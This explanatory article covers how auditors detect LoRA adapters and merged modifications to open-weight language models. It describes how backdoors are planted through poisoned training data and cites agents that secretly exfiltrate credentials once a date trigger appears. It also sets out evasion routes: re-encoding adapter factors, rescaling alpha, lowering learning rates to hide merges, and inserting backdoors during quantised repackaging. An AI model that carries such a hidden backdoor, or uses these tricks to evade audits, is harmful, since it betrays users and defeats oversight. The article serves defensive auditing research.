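# How to Detect LoRA and Adapter Modifications to Open-Weight Language Models

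## What is a LoRA adapter, and what would an auditor want to detect?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes how a large language model behaves by training a small set of extra weights while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The extra weights form a LoRA adapter, a small file that its maker can publish separately and anyone with a copy of the model can load. An adapter may give a model a house style or a working knowledge of an obscure programming language. It may also remove the model's refusals or add a behaviour that its maker has not disclosed, which is why someone might want to inspect it before use.

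A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies them by weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers learned in training. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. A full fine-tune can change every weight, so it produces a new model as large as the original. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a way to avoid storing a full-size model for each fine-tune. Their example was GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, for which each fine-tuned copy took up 350GB.

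### The update and its size

Hu and colleagues started from a hypothesis: the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix lies mostly along a few directions. If so, there is no need to learn a full grid of changes. Two thin matrices, A and B, will do, and their product stands in for the grid. For a weight matrix W with input x and output y, the computation becomes

y = Wx + (alpha/r)BAx

W belongs to the base model, the published model that the adapter modifies, and stays frozen during training. If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank. A first reduces the input x to r numbers, each of which measures how far x points along one direction. B then expands those r numbers into a vector of the same size as Wx, and the model adds the two. A rank-1 adapter can only shift the output along a single line, by an amount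 that depends on a single feature of the input, while a rank-16 adapter can combine sixteen such shifts.

A and B change the model's behaviour through the update ΔW = (alpha/r)BA, and many different pairs of A and B give the same update. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the update is zero and the model begins as an exact copy of the base.

Alpha is a constant that sets the strength of the update. Hu and colleagues treat it as roughly interchangeable with the learning rate, and they divide it by r so that changing the rank requires less retuning. Alpha matters more to an auditor, because A and B alone do not determine the size of the update, and doubling alpha doubles the change to every matrix. Scaling conventions also differ. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, write the scaling as a single factor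 s that generally depends on the rank. Their collection of adapters includes rsLoRA, a variant that divides alpha by the square root of r. For the same alpha at rank 16, this makes the scaling factor four times as large as dividing by r does.

Hu and colleagues found that an adapter rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288. An adapter of full rank on every matrix, with the bias terms trained as well, has roughly the freedom of a full fine-tune. A low-rank adapter can still change the model substantially, because rank limits how many directions the update has but not how far it moves the model along them.

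A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. In a rank 16 adapter for that matrix, A and B each have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 entries, which makes 131,072 together, or 0.78% of the original. In general, an adapter of rank r has r times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this formula for adapters of rank 8, which would be half as large for the same matrix.

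A real adapter covers many matrices. In a 32-layer model, adapting two matrices of this size per layer produces 64 pairs, which contain about 8.4 million numbers and take up about 17MB at two bytes per number. The saving grows with the size of the model. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3 at rank 4, changing two matrices in each attention block (the part of a layer that relates words to one another), and reduced the file to be stored from 350GB to 35MB. At that size, a hundred adapted versions need about 354GB of storage, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35TB.

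Three variants recur in work on detection. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, a study that builds a detector for backdoored adapters, set them out side by side:

- QLoRA trains an ordinary LoRA adapter on top of a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight, which saves memory.
- DoRA splits each weight matrix into magnitudes and directions and applies the low-rank update to the directions.
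- AdaLoRA writes the update as a product of three matrices, the middle one holding importance values, and uses these to give some weight matrices more rank than others.

### Loading, swapping and merging

A user can load an adapter beside the model. The software computes Wx and (alpha/r)BAx separately and adds the results. Because W never changes, the user can unload the adapter to restore the base model exactly, or swap in a different adapter while the base stays in memory. Hugging Face, which runs the main public hub for models, lists loading, adding, training, switching and deleting adapters among the operations its standard library supports, on its documentation page *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) names vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, as efficient ways to deploy adapted models. A single server can keep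 several adapters ready at once.

An agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own next actions, can swap adapters during a task without a human deciding when. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) tests this with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and adapters for invented programming languages. The paper acknowledges that the convenience of swapping adapters could also make it easier to add undesirable specialisations to an open model, but notes that a full fine-tune could already do anything an adapter can.

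The remaining option is to merge the adapter into the model. The user computes W + (alpha/r)BA once for every adapted matrix, stores the result in place of W, and can then discard the adapter. As Liu and colleagues point out, the merged model has the same shape as an ordinary one, so it runs on standard serving software and needs no extra computation per word. Anyone who kept the adapter can subtract the same product to recover W, apart from rounding. But a person who receives only the merged checkpoint (the complete file of a model's weights) has no separate adapter file to examine.

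If an adapter is loaded but not merged, comparing the base model file with the published original won't reveal it, because the two match bit for bit even though the running system may behave quite differently. After a merge, the files differ, but the comparison can't distinguish a harmless adapter from a harmful one.

### How many adapters are in circulation

Liu and colleagues (2026) put the number of LoRA adapters on the Hugging Face hub in the hundreds of thousands. No exact recent count seems to exist. Hugging Face (2026) reports more than two million public models in 2025 and describes growth in adapters and other derivatives, but gives no separate figure for adapters. Sun and colleagues cite a count of over 10,000 adapters in January 2024, with more than 100,000 downloads. Even allowing for differences in what each count includes, the number of adapters has grown roughly tenfold or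 more in about two years.

Many public adapters fail for mundane reasons. When Liu and colleagues collected adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, they discarded some whose matrices did not fit the base model named on the label and others with extremely large or undefined values. After these and several other filters, 958 remained. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) sampled 80 public adapters from two model families and checked whether each would work on the base model the auditors had specified, and six passed. Among the adapters that loaded, 66% were made for a different base model, and another 18% had updates so close to zero that they had almost no effect.

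Those figures overstate how many adapters are broken. The sample followed the hub's search ranking, so it was not uniform, and the audit counts an adapter built for a neighbouring version of a model as a failure, even though it may work well on the version it was built for. Still, the audit shows that not every anomaly on the hub is an attack.

### Four questions and four positions

"Detection" can mean at least four things, and a method that settles one of them may be no help with the rest.

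An auditor may want to know whether an adapter is attached to a model or merged into it. A customer who pays for the unmodified published model has reason to check. Finding an adapter doesn't establish that the model is harmful. The adapter may not even change the model's behaviour, as the near-zero adapters in *Audit Before You Merge* show.

An auditor would also want to know what the adapter does. A hospital that downloads an adapter for summarising case notes, for example, would want to know what else the training changed, whether or not anyone meant harm.

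An adapter's weights contain no record of its maker's intent. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that includes new experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish hidden behaviours triggered by a cue from "safety alignment drift", in which a fine-tuned model refuses too little or too much without any cue. They found that entirely benign training examples can weaken a model's safety training, so an adapter can be dangerous even if nobody intended harm. A researcher may also openly publish an adapter that removes refusals in order to study the result. A "malicious adapter detector" therefore usually measures whether an adapter resembles others that researchers deliberately corrupted, rather than malice itself.

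Finally, an auditor would want to know who trained the adapter, on what data, and starting from which model. An account name on a hub identifies at most the uploader. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face list the model they derive from.

How far an auditor can get with any of these depends on what the auditor holds.

| The auditor holds | What this allows | What is missing |
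|---|---|---|
| The adapter file | Computing the exact update for every matrix; running it as well, given a copy of the base | The training data, the purpose and any hidden cue |
| A merged checkpoint and its base | Recovering the update by subtracting one set of weights from the other | A way to tell one adapter's contribution from any other change made along the way |
| A checkpoint without its base | Running the model and recording its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes | The reference point for a subtraction |
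| Only an API, a connection for sending prompts and receiving replies | Comparing replies, and sometimes the probabilities of individual words | All the weights |

Sun and colleagues design their detector for someone who has the adapter file but knows nothing about the training data, the settings, the task or the cue. A person browsing a hub is roughly in this position. A customer of a hosted model doesn't have the file, so they can't use a detector that needs A and B.

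### Backdoors, and how to score a detector

Most of the research concerns adapters that contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Sun and colleagues write this as a function that returns the model's normal output when the trigger is absent from input x and the attacker's chosen output when it is present. To install a backdoor, the attacker inserts the trigger into some examples in an ordinary training set, replaces the correct answers to those examples with the desired ones, and trains an adapter in the usual way, which can be done on consumer-grade graphics cards. The attacker also wants the adapter to do its advertised job well so that people will download it, which is why a good score on normal test questions is weak evidence of safety.

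The simplest trigger is a rare word. Li and colleagues list others from the literature, including long templates, topics, cues that carry over from one language to another, and numerical patterns fed straight into the model in place of text. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a condition on the input, which makes the search much larger than a search for a string.

Suppose an adapter classifies film reviews as positive or negative, but its maker has trained it to label any review containing the phrase "copper teapot" as positive. An auditor who knows the phrase inserts it into 200 negative reviews, and the adapter labels 190 of them positive. The attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears, is 95%. A repair should lower this rate. Sun and colleagues report that one method of cleaning a backdoored model cut it from 100% to 7.2%,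 while accuracy on normal inputs stayed at about 96%.

Evaluating a detector requires other measures, such as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC). If a detector gives each adapter a suspicion score, the AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one backdoored and one clean adapter in which the backdoored adapter scores higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose three backdoored adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored adapter scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing would average 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

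To act on the scores, the auditor also needs a threshold. At 0.5, the detector catches two of the three backdoored adapters and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive and still catches two backdoored adapters. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that the chosen threshold is good. Auditors usually choose a threshold using a calibration set, a collection of adapters whose status they already know, and that threshold may work poorly on other adapters.

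Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms on a large public hub. If 100 out of 100,000 adapters had a backdoor (an invented proportion, since nobody knows the real one), a detector that caught all 100 with a false positive rate of 1% would also flag 999 clean adapters. About ten in every eleven of its alarms would be false.

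## How does inspecting an adapter differ from inspecting a full weight edit?

An auditor can receive the same change in behaviour as a separate adapter file, a checkpoint with an adapter merged into it, or a full fine-tune. A natural first check is to hash the base weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. If the hash matches the publisher's, the auditor has the weights the publisher released.

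| Object | What the auditor holds | What to subtract | Hash of the base weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter file | A, B and alpha, with the base model in its own file | Nothing | Matches, whatever the adapter does |
| Merged adapter | One checkpoint | The exact base that went into the merge | Fails |
| Full fine-tune | One checkpoint | The base from which training started | Fails |

The base model's hash doesn't cover a loaded adapter, so the operator also has to know which adapters the server loads and hash those. A hash mismatch doesn't identify the cause, since even a harmless conversion to another number format produces one. Hashing each weight matrix separately helps a little. If somebody merged an adapter into only the attention matrices, the hashes of all the other matrices still match, so the auditor knows to inspect the attention matrices.

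### What the separate file provides

The separate file is the easiest of the three to inspect. It contains the exact update, and the name of each stored pair identifies the layer and matrix that the pair modifies. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), for example, the adapters modify seven matrices in each of the 28 layers of a small Qwen model, so there are 196 updates to examine. Some adapter files also contain full replacement copies of a few layers, so it helps to list everything in the file before assuming that it contains only A and B.

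The rank of an adapter's update is also bounded. Singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses a matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a strength called a singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A 4,096 by 4,096 update from a rank-16 adapter has at most 16, while one from a full fine-tune can have 4,096. An auditor can therefore list every direction in which an adapter acts, but can't tell from the list what those directions do.

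### Many pairs of factors, one update

Two adapter files can differ in every number and still change the model in exactly the same way. For example, suppose a rank-1 adapter for a 2 by 2 matrix has B = (3, 1)ᵀ and A = (1, 2), ignoring the scaling factor. The product BA has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). Doubling B and halving A gives B = (6, 2)ᵀ and A = (0.5, 1), which have the same product, so the model behaves exactly as before.

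At higher ranks there is far more freedom. For any invertible r by r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so BG and G⁻¹A can replace B and A. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) states this symmetry for LoRA factors in general. At rank 16, G has 256 entries, and anyone who wants to re-encode an adapter can choose a different G for each adapted matrix. It takes no training and no data. It also changes the file's hash, so a blocklist of known bad files would miss the re-encoded copy.

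Any statistic that treats A and B separately is therefore fragile. In the example, re-encoding raises the ratio of B's length to A's from √10/√5 ≈ 1.41 to 5.66. The detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* computes most of its features on the product BA, which re-encoding doesn't change. But one of its candidate features is the logarithm of the ratio between the sizes of B and A, which an uploader can set to any value.

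In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters when a neural network learns from adapter weights. In one task, the network had to identify attributes of the bird photographs used to train adapters for an image generator. Three standard networks that read the raw factors scored an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.50, which is chance. The paper's W2T method, which first converts each update to a standard form, reached 0.74. The raw factors were more useful for predicting how well a language adapter would do on a set of science questions, where the same three kinds of network produced correlations between 0.72 and 0.92, against 0.99 for W2T. Those adapters came from a research collection in which nobody was trying to mislead the predictor, and an auditor of public uploads can't assume that.

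### Getting the singular values from a small matrix

The obvious remedy is to multiply out BA and take the SVD of the result, but doing this for a couple of hundred large matrices per adapter is slow. Han and colleagues use a shortcut that several backdoor detectors share. It relies on the QR decomposition, which splits a tall, thin matrix into two parts: Q, whose columns are perpendicular to one another and have length one, and R, a small square matrix that records the lengths of the original columns and the angles between them. The steps are:

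1. Decompose both factors, so that B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Substitute these into the product, which gives BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.
3. Take the SVD of the middle part, M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is only r by r.

Q_B and Q_A place M's directions in the larger space without stretching them, so BA has the same nonzero singular values as M. Multiplying these values by alpha/r gives the singular values of the actual update.

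In the rank-1 example, R_B is the length of B, √10, and R_A is the length of A, √5. M is their product, √50, or about 7.07. After the re-encoding, the lengths are 2√10 and √5/2, and their product is still √50. At higher ranks, multiplying lengths is not enough because the columns of B may overlap. The remaining entries of R record this overlap.

Han and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of (d + k)r² + r³ operations, compared with dkr for working with the full matrix. With d = k = 4096 and r = 16, that is about 2.1 million operations compared with 268 million. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) computes all of its detector's spectral features from M. A detector that also uses the directions needs a sign convention as well, because flipping the signs of a matching input and output direction together leaves the update unchanged.

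### What a merge does to the update

After a merge, the auditor has to subtract the base weights from the checkpoint's weights to see the change. In exact arithmetic, the difference would be (alpha/r)BA, with rank at most r. The auditor would lose only the particular A and B, which were arbitrary because many pairs of matrices give the same product. But real checkpoints store rounded weights, so the difference also contains rounding error.

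Developers commonly store open models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the gap between neighbouring values near a weight w as

u(w) = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For a weight near 0.02, the logarithm is about −5.6, which rounds down to −6, and the gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. If the base is also in bfloat16, its weights already sit on representable values, and any change smaller than half a gap rounds back to where it started. A change of 0.00005 to a weight near 0.02 therefore vanishes. The same change to a weight near 0.001 survives, because the gap there is only 0.0000076.

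Whether an entry of the update survives rounding depends on the base weight it is added to as well as on its own size. The difference between the edited and base weights is therefore only nearly low rank, because it is the sum of a low-rank update and a rounding error that has no low-rank structure.

The effect of rounding depends on the size of the update. Suppose the gap between representable values is 0.00012 throughout a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and a rank-16 update changes a typical entry by 0.0003. If the update is spread evenly over its sixteen directions, each has a singular value of about 0.31. Rounding errors that behave like independent noise would have a largest singular value of about 0.0045. The update's sixteen singular values would be nearly seventy times larger than that, so an auditor could read off the rank and recover the update with little error. If the typical entry changed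 by 0.00003 instead, rounding would erase almost all of the update and much of its effect on the model.

Checkpoint differences contain many zeros. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) subtracted pairs of bfloat16 checkpoints and found that 48% of the entries were exactly zero for a 1-billion-weight model. For models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the share was between 26% and 79% after reinforcement learning or training on preferred and rejected replies. These were not merged adapters, and a merge would probably lose less of the update to rounding. Training that stores its weights in bfloat16 rounds them after every tiny step. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) notes that a step of 0.00001 cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004, and 88% of the weights in one part of a robot-control model are that large. LoRA training accumulates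 its steps in A and B, where B starts from zero and can record very small numbers, and the merge then rounds the total once.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that reinforcement learning leaves many more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, so an auditor shouldn't treat a patchy difference as a sign of tampering. The paper also warns against counting changed weights with a fixed tolerance, since the smallest possible change varies with the size of the weight.

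Quantisation, which compresses weights to fewer bits, does more damage. A 4-bit format has 16 levels. If these are evenly spaced over a block of weights from −0.06 to 0.06, they are 0.008 apart, and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.004, eighty times the change of 0.00005 in the earlier example. An auditor who subtracts a 16-bit base from a 4-bit checkpoint therefore mostly sees compression error, even in matrices that the adapter never touched. An auditor who knows the compression settings could remove much of this error by first compressing the base in the same way. Compressed checkpoints are common. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) note in *SilentCall*, a study of backdoored agents, that others quickly repackage released models in compressed formats, which many local users then run, and that whoever does the repackaging could insert a backdoor.

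### Recovering a base that nobody published

Subtraction requires the base model's weights, which the auditor may not have. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that they can be recovered from several models that each have a different LoRA adapter merged into the same base. The paper presents its method, Spectral DeTuning, as an attack, because a company might release only safety-trained versions of a model and assume that the original weights are out of reach. An auditor can use the same method to recover the base, then subtract it from each model to inspect the changes.

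The method assumes that all the checkpoints come from one unknown base W, so that each is W plus its own low-rank update. For each matrix it works as follows:

1. Average the checkpoints to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each checkpoint and keep only the r strongest pieces of the SVD. This is the current estimate of that checkpoint's update.
3. Subtract each estimated update from its checkpoint and average the results to get a better guess at W.
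4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles.

Horwitz and colleagues also start with a rank below r and raise it gradually, which made the procedure faster and more accurate. The procedure needs no training data and does not require running the model.

Five adapters from a public marketplace were enough to recover the original weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Recovery of Mistral-7B, a language model, used twelve adapters from supervised fine-tuning or eight from preference training. With the supervised adapters, the mean squared error, averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale, fell to about 10⁻¹⁶·⁵, compared with 10⁻⁸·⁷ for taking one of the fine-tuned models as the base. Rounding to bfloat16, with a gap of 0.00012 between adjacent values, would by itself leave an error of around 10⁻⁹, so these checkpoints were presumably stored at higher precision. Recovery from ordinary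 bfloat16 uploads may be less precise.

Horwitz and colleagues' method for estimating adapter rank may be more useful to an auditor than their recovery of the base weights. When two merged checkpoints share a base, subtracting one from the other cancels the base and leaves the difference between two low-rank updates. The rank of that difference is at most the sum of the two updates' ranks, so two rank-16 merges differ by a matrix of rank 32 at most. Checkpoints with different bases generally differ by a full-rank matrix. With enough pairs, the researchers could solve for the rank of every adapter, and their estimates were correct in all of the hundreds of combinations they tried. They also added a model built on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set built on version 1.5 and identified it by its full-rank differences from the others.

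The method does not extend to full fine-tunes because their updates lack the low rank it relies on. By definition, the recovered base is whatever the checkpoints have in common, so it would include any backdoor they all inherited.

### Does LoRA leave a recognisable mark on the weights?

An auditor with a checkpoint and its base might want to know whether the change came from LoRA or from a full fine-tune. The most direct evidence of LoRA is a low-rank difference between the two. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found another sign in the tuned matrix itself. They took the SVD of each matrix before and after training, then used cosine similarity to compare the tuned version's ten singular vectors with the largest singular values against all the singular vectors of the base. They call a tuned vector an "intruder dimension" if its similarity to every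 base vector is below a chosen threshold.

LoRA produced intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did, even at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. This difference depends on the LoRA settings. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had no intruder dimensions when alpha was twice the rank. When alpha was fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had them, and higher learning rates produced more of them.

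Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when an intruder should appear. From the singular values of a base matrix they compute a critical strength θ. An update of generic orientation should create an intruder once its largest singular value exceeds θ. For a trained adapter, this gives a critical multiplier

s* = θ / ((alpha/r) σ₁(BA))

where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA. If s* is below 1, the adapter is already strong enough. Across 18 adapters, the prediction fell within a factor of two of the measured value on 82% of layers. That sounds better than it is, since assigning every layer the median measured value for its adapter did equally well at 83%. The more convincing result is that the formula separated matrices with intruders from matrices without them at an average AUROC of 0.89, using no fitted parameters.

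The theory also explains the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA. In Xie and Alanwar's full fine-tunes of Qwen and Llama, the update was spread over roughly 345 to 385 directions, and its strongest relevant component was less than 1% of θ in the median layer. LoRA concentrates its update in at most r directions, so it is much more likely to cross θ.

An intruder dimension in a checkpoint is a hint that somebody merged an adapter, but the lack of one is very weak evidence against a merge. At rank 256, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in 91% of the adapted matrices of Mistral-7B, 8% to 17% of those of Qwen and Llama, and none in OLMo-2. Halving the learning rate reduced the Mistral figure to 27%, so lowering it would be an easy first step for anyone who wanted to hide a merge from this test.

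Shuttleworth and colleagues connect intruders with forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model had, but intruders are not a sign of malice. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, shrinking the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength reversed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. *VeFA* (2025) objects to the definition of intruders, arguing that low similarity to individual base vectors need not mean that the model has forgotten anything, and proposes comparing whole subspaces instead. The geometry gives this objection some support, since a direction made of equal parts of 4,096 perpendicular base vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them but lies entirely within the space they span.

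Luong and Chen (2026) measured the strength of LoRA updates in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*. In BERT and RoBERTa, two older and smaller language models, the largest singular value of the update was far below that of the base matrix in every layer they compared. The update's leading direction was also only weakly aligned with the main directions of the base. These results are compatible with intruders, because a vector can rank among a matrix's top ten without its singular value coming near the largest. The difference in size gives auditors a reason to subtract the base before studying the spectrum, since the base otherwise dominates it.

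Luong and Chen are concerned with backdoors that were already in the base model before anyone trained an adapter. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) found that such attacks still succeed nearly 100% of the time after clean training with LoRA-style methods. Luong and Chen think this happens because the adapter's update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions, whereas the usual explanation is that low rank leaves the adapter too little capacity to overwrite the backdoor. In their simplified linear model, a clean adapter overrides the backdoor once its scaling factor exceeds a threshold, which grows with the ratio of the base's largest singular value to that of the adapter's update, BA. If the ratio were 20 and the alignment terms cancelled out, the scaling factor would have to exceed 20, whereas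 the common choice of alpha = 2r gives 2. The linear model only crudely approximates a deep network, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on it. A clean adapter will probably not repair a backdoored base, so a matching base hash is reassuring only if the auditor trusts the published base.

### Measuring drift in a whole checkpoint

An auditor who receives a whole checkpoint could measure how far the weights moved instead of analyzing the spectrum. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this approach on backdoored agents built from two Qwen3 models. The agents behaved normally until the date in their instructions reached 2026, then sent the user's credentials to an outside address while carrying out the requested task. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

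Their drift measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap, at any value, between the share of weights below that value in the base matrix and the share in the fine-tuned one. They computed it on a sample of 100,000 weights per matrix and kept the highest result for each model. For comparison, they trained a benign model with the same recipe on the same conversations, minus the poisoned half.

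| Model | Benign drift | Poisoned drift | Ratio | Ratio at equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

In both cases, the poisoned model's weights drifted further than the benign model's. But the benign 8B model drifted about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no fixed threshold could separate poisoned models from benign ones. All fine-tuning moves weights, and more data or a higher learning rate generally moves them further. The ratio of a suspect model's drift to a benign model's is meaningful only when the two models match in everything except the poison.

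A benign comparison model is hard to obtain because the auditor needs the suspect model's training recipe and the harmless part of its data, and a dishonest publisher can misstate both. Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how much mismatch in recipe or data would make the comparison unreliable. They also trained only one benign model of each size, so nobody knows how much the drift varies between benign training runs.

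Pallakonda and colleagues report ratios at equal training steps because the poisoned models had roughly twice as much data and trained for about twice as many steps, which could itself explain the difference. These ratios only partly rule out that explanation, because they compare a poisoned run at its halfway point with a benign run at its end. If the learning rate fell during each run, as it usually does, the poisoned model had taken larger steps up to that point. The 8B ratio of 1.25 is also below the threshold of 1.3 that they suggest for flagging a model, and for that model they rely on a second test, which compares activations.

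The audited checkpoints were trained with rank-64 LoRA, so the experiment tested merged adapters, and its results may not carry over to full fine-tunes. For merged adapters, the KS statistic discards most of the evidence because it compares the distributions of weight values and ignores their positions. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would ruin the model but leave the statistic at zero. An auditor running the test already needs the base checkpoint, and can subtract it from the modified one to examine the update directly.

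## Can a backdoored adapter be recognised from its weights alone?

An auditor who has an adapter's exact update can look for a pattern that distinguishes backdoored adapters from clean ones. The auditor doesn't need to run the base model or guess the trigger, so in principle this method could screen every upload to a hub. Three detectors of this kind score close to 100% on adapters that resemble their calibration sets. On attacks missing from those sets, their results range from excellent to worse than chance.

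### Why a backdoor might leave a mark

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* predicts that one singular value of a backdoored adapter's update will stand well above the others, because a single component of the SVD could implement a rule as simple as a backdoor's. That component's input direction would respond to the trigger, and its output direction would push the model towards the attacker's reply. Learning to answer science questions or write code presumably takes many smaller adjustments along different directions. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) also expect a backdoor to produce a more drastic and more localised change than ordinary training does, because it has to override the model's normal behaviour, usually after training on only a few examples.

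Neither argument is conclusive. Many harmless tasks are simple too. An adapter that classifies film reviews, for example, only has to produce one of two words. A backdoored adapter also has to learn its advertised task, usually from far more examples than it sees of the backdoor. In the training sets behind these detectors, between 1% and 5% of the examples were poisoned. The weight update therefore combines a small, simple rule with more extensive ordinary learning, and only experiments can show whether the rule can be detected.

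*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* tests the hypothesis fairly directly in one experiment. The backdoored adapters, built for a small Llama model, produced replies such as "HACKED" when the trigger appeared. The researchers took the strongest output direction of the update to one attention matrix and found the twenty words in the model's vocabulary that it favoured most. They recorded the rank of the first form of "HACK" in that list, or 21 if it was absent. Clean adapters averaged 21.0. Adapters trained with 5% poisoned examples averaged 4.75, and those with 3% averaged 9.59, so the leading direction often favoured the attacker's reply. At 1% the average was 20.35, barely different from that of clean adapters.

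### Describing a spectrum in a few numbers

The spectrum of an update is the list of its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. Five statistics recur in the detectors:

- The top singular value, σ₁, is the strength of the strongest direction.
- The Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), measures the size of the whole update. Squaring every entry of the matrix, adding the squares and taking the root gives the same number.
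- Energy concentration, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ), is the strongest direction's share of the total.
- Spectral entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how evenly the total is spread. Here pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values.
- Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance.

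Two invented rank-4 updates with the same Frobenius norm show how these behave. One has a flat spectrum, and the other has a single dominant singular value.

| Statistic | Flat spectrum (5, 5, 5, 5) | Dominated spectrum (9.85, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top singular value | 5 | 9.85 |
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 10 |
| Energy concentration | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.39 | 0.80 |

The values in the dominated spectrum add up to 12.85, so the concentration, which is the large value's share of the total, is 9.85/12.85, or 0.767. Each small value has a share of 0.078. The large value contributes 0.204 to the entropy and each of the three small ones contributes 0.199, for a total of 0.80. In the flat spectrum every share is 0.25, and the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, the maximum for four values. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an "effective rank", which is 4 for the flat spectrum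 and about 2.2 for the dominated one. The two updates have the same Frobenius norm, so an auditor who looked only at that norm could not tell them apart.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* calculates kurtosis from the entries of the matrix. The kurtosis is 1 if half the entries are 1 and half are −1, 3 if the entries follow a bell curve, and about 98 if the matrix has 99 zeros and one large entry. Pitzalis and colleagues apply the same formula to the singular values and subtract 3, so the two papers' kurtosis figures are not comparable.

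The published formulas for these features take the update to be BA and leave out the factor alpha/r. If an uploader multiplied B by ten and divided alpha by ten, the model's behaviour would be unchanged, but the top singular value and the Frobenius norm of BA would be ten times larger. Concentration, entropy and the kurtosis of the entries would stay the same, since they depend only on proportions. Including alpha/r in the formulas prevents this rescaling from changing the singular value and the norm.

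### Reading every entry of the update

The detector that Sun and colleagues built, PEFTGuard, skips the summary statistics and passes the update itself to a neural network. An attention block has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output, and PEFTGuard normally uses the updates to two of them:

1. Multiply out BA for the query and value matrices in every layer.
2. Stack the results. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the stack contains 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or about 1.07 billion numbers.
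3. Pass the stack through a convolutional layer, which slides small grids of learned weights over the matrices and condenses each patch.
4. Pass the condensed version through ordinary network layers that output "clean" or "backdoored".

The classifier's input is the product of A and B, so re-encoding the two matrices without changing their product has no effect, and adapters of every rank produce a stack of the same shape. That shape depends on the base model, so a model with different dimensions needs a new classifier.

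When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages over large blocks, accuracy on adapters for news classification fell from 98% to 50%. With a layer that keeps the maximum of each block, accuracy was 89%. Most of the evidence therefore seems to lie in local patterns and extreme values, which fits the idea that backdoors make localised changes.

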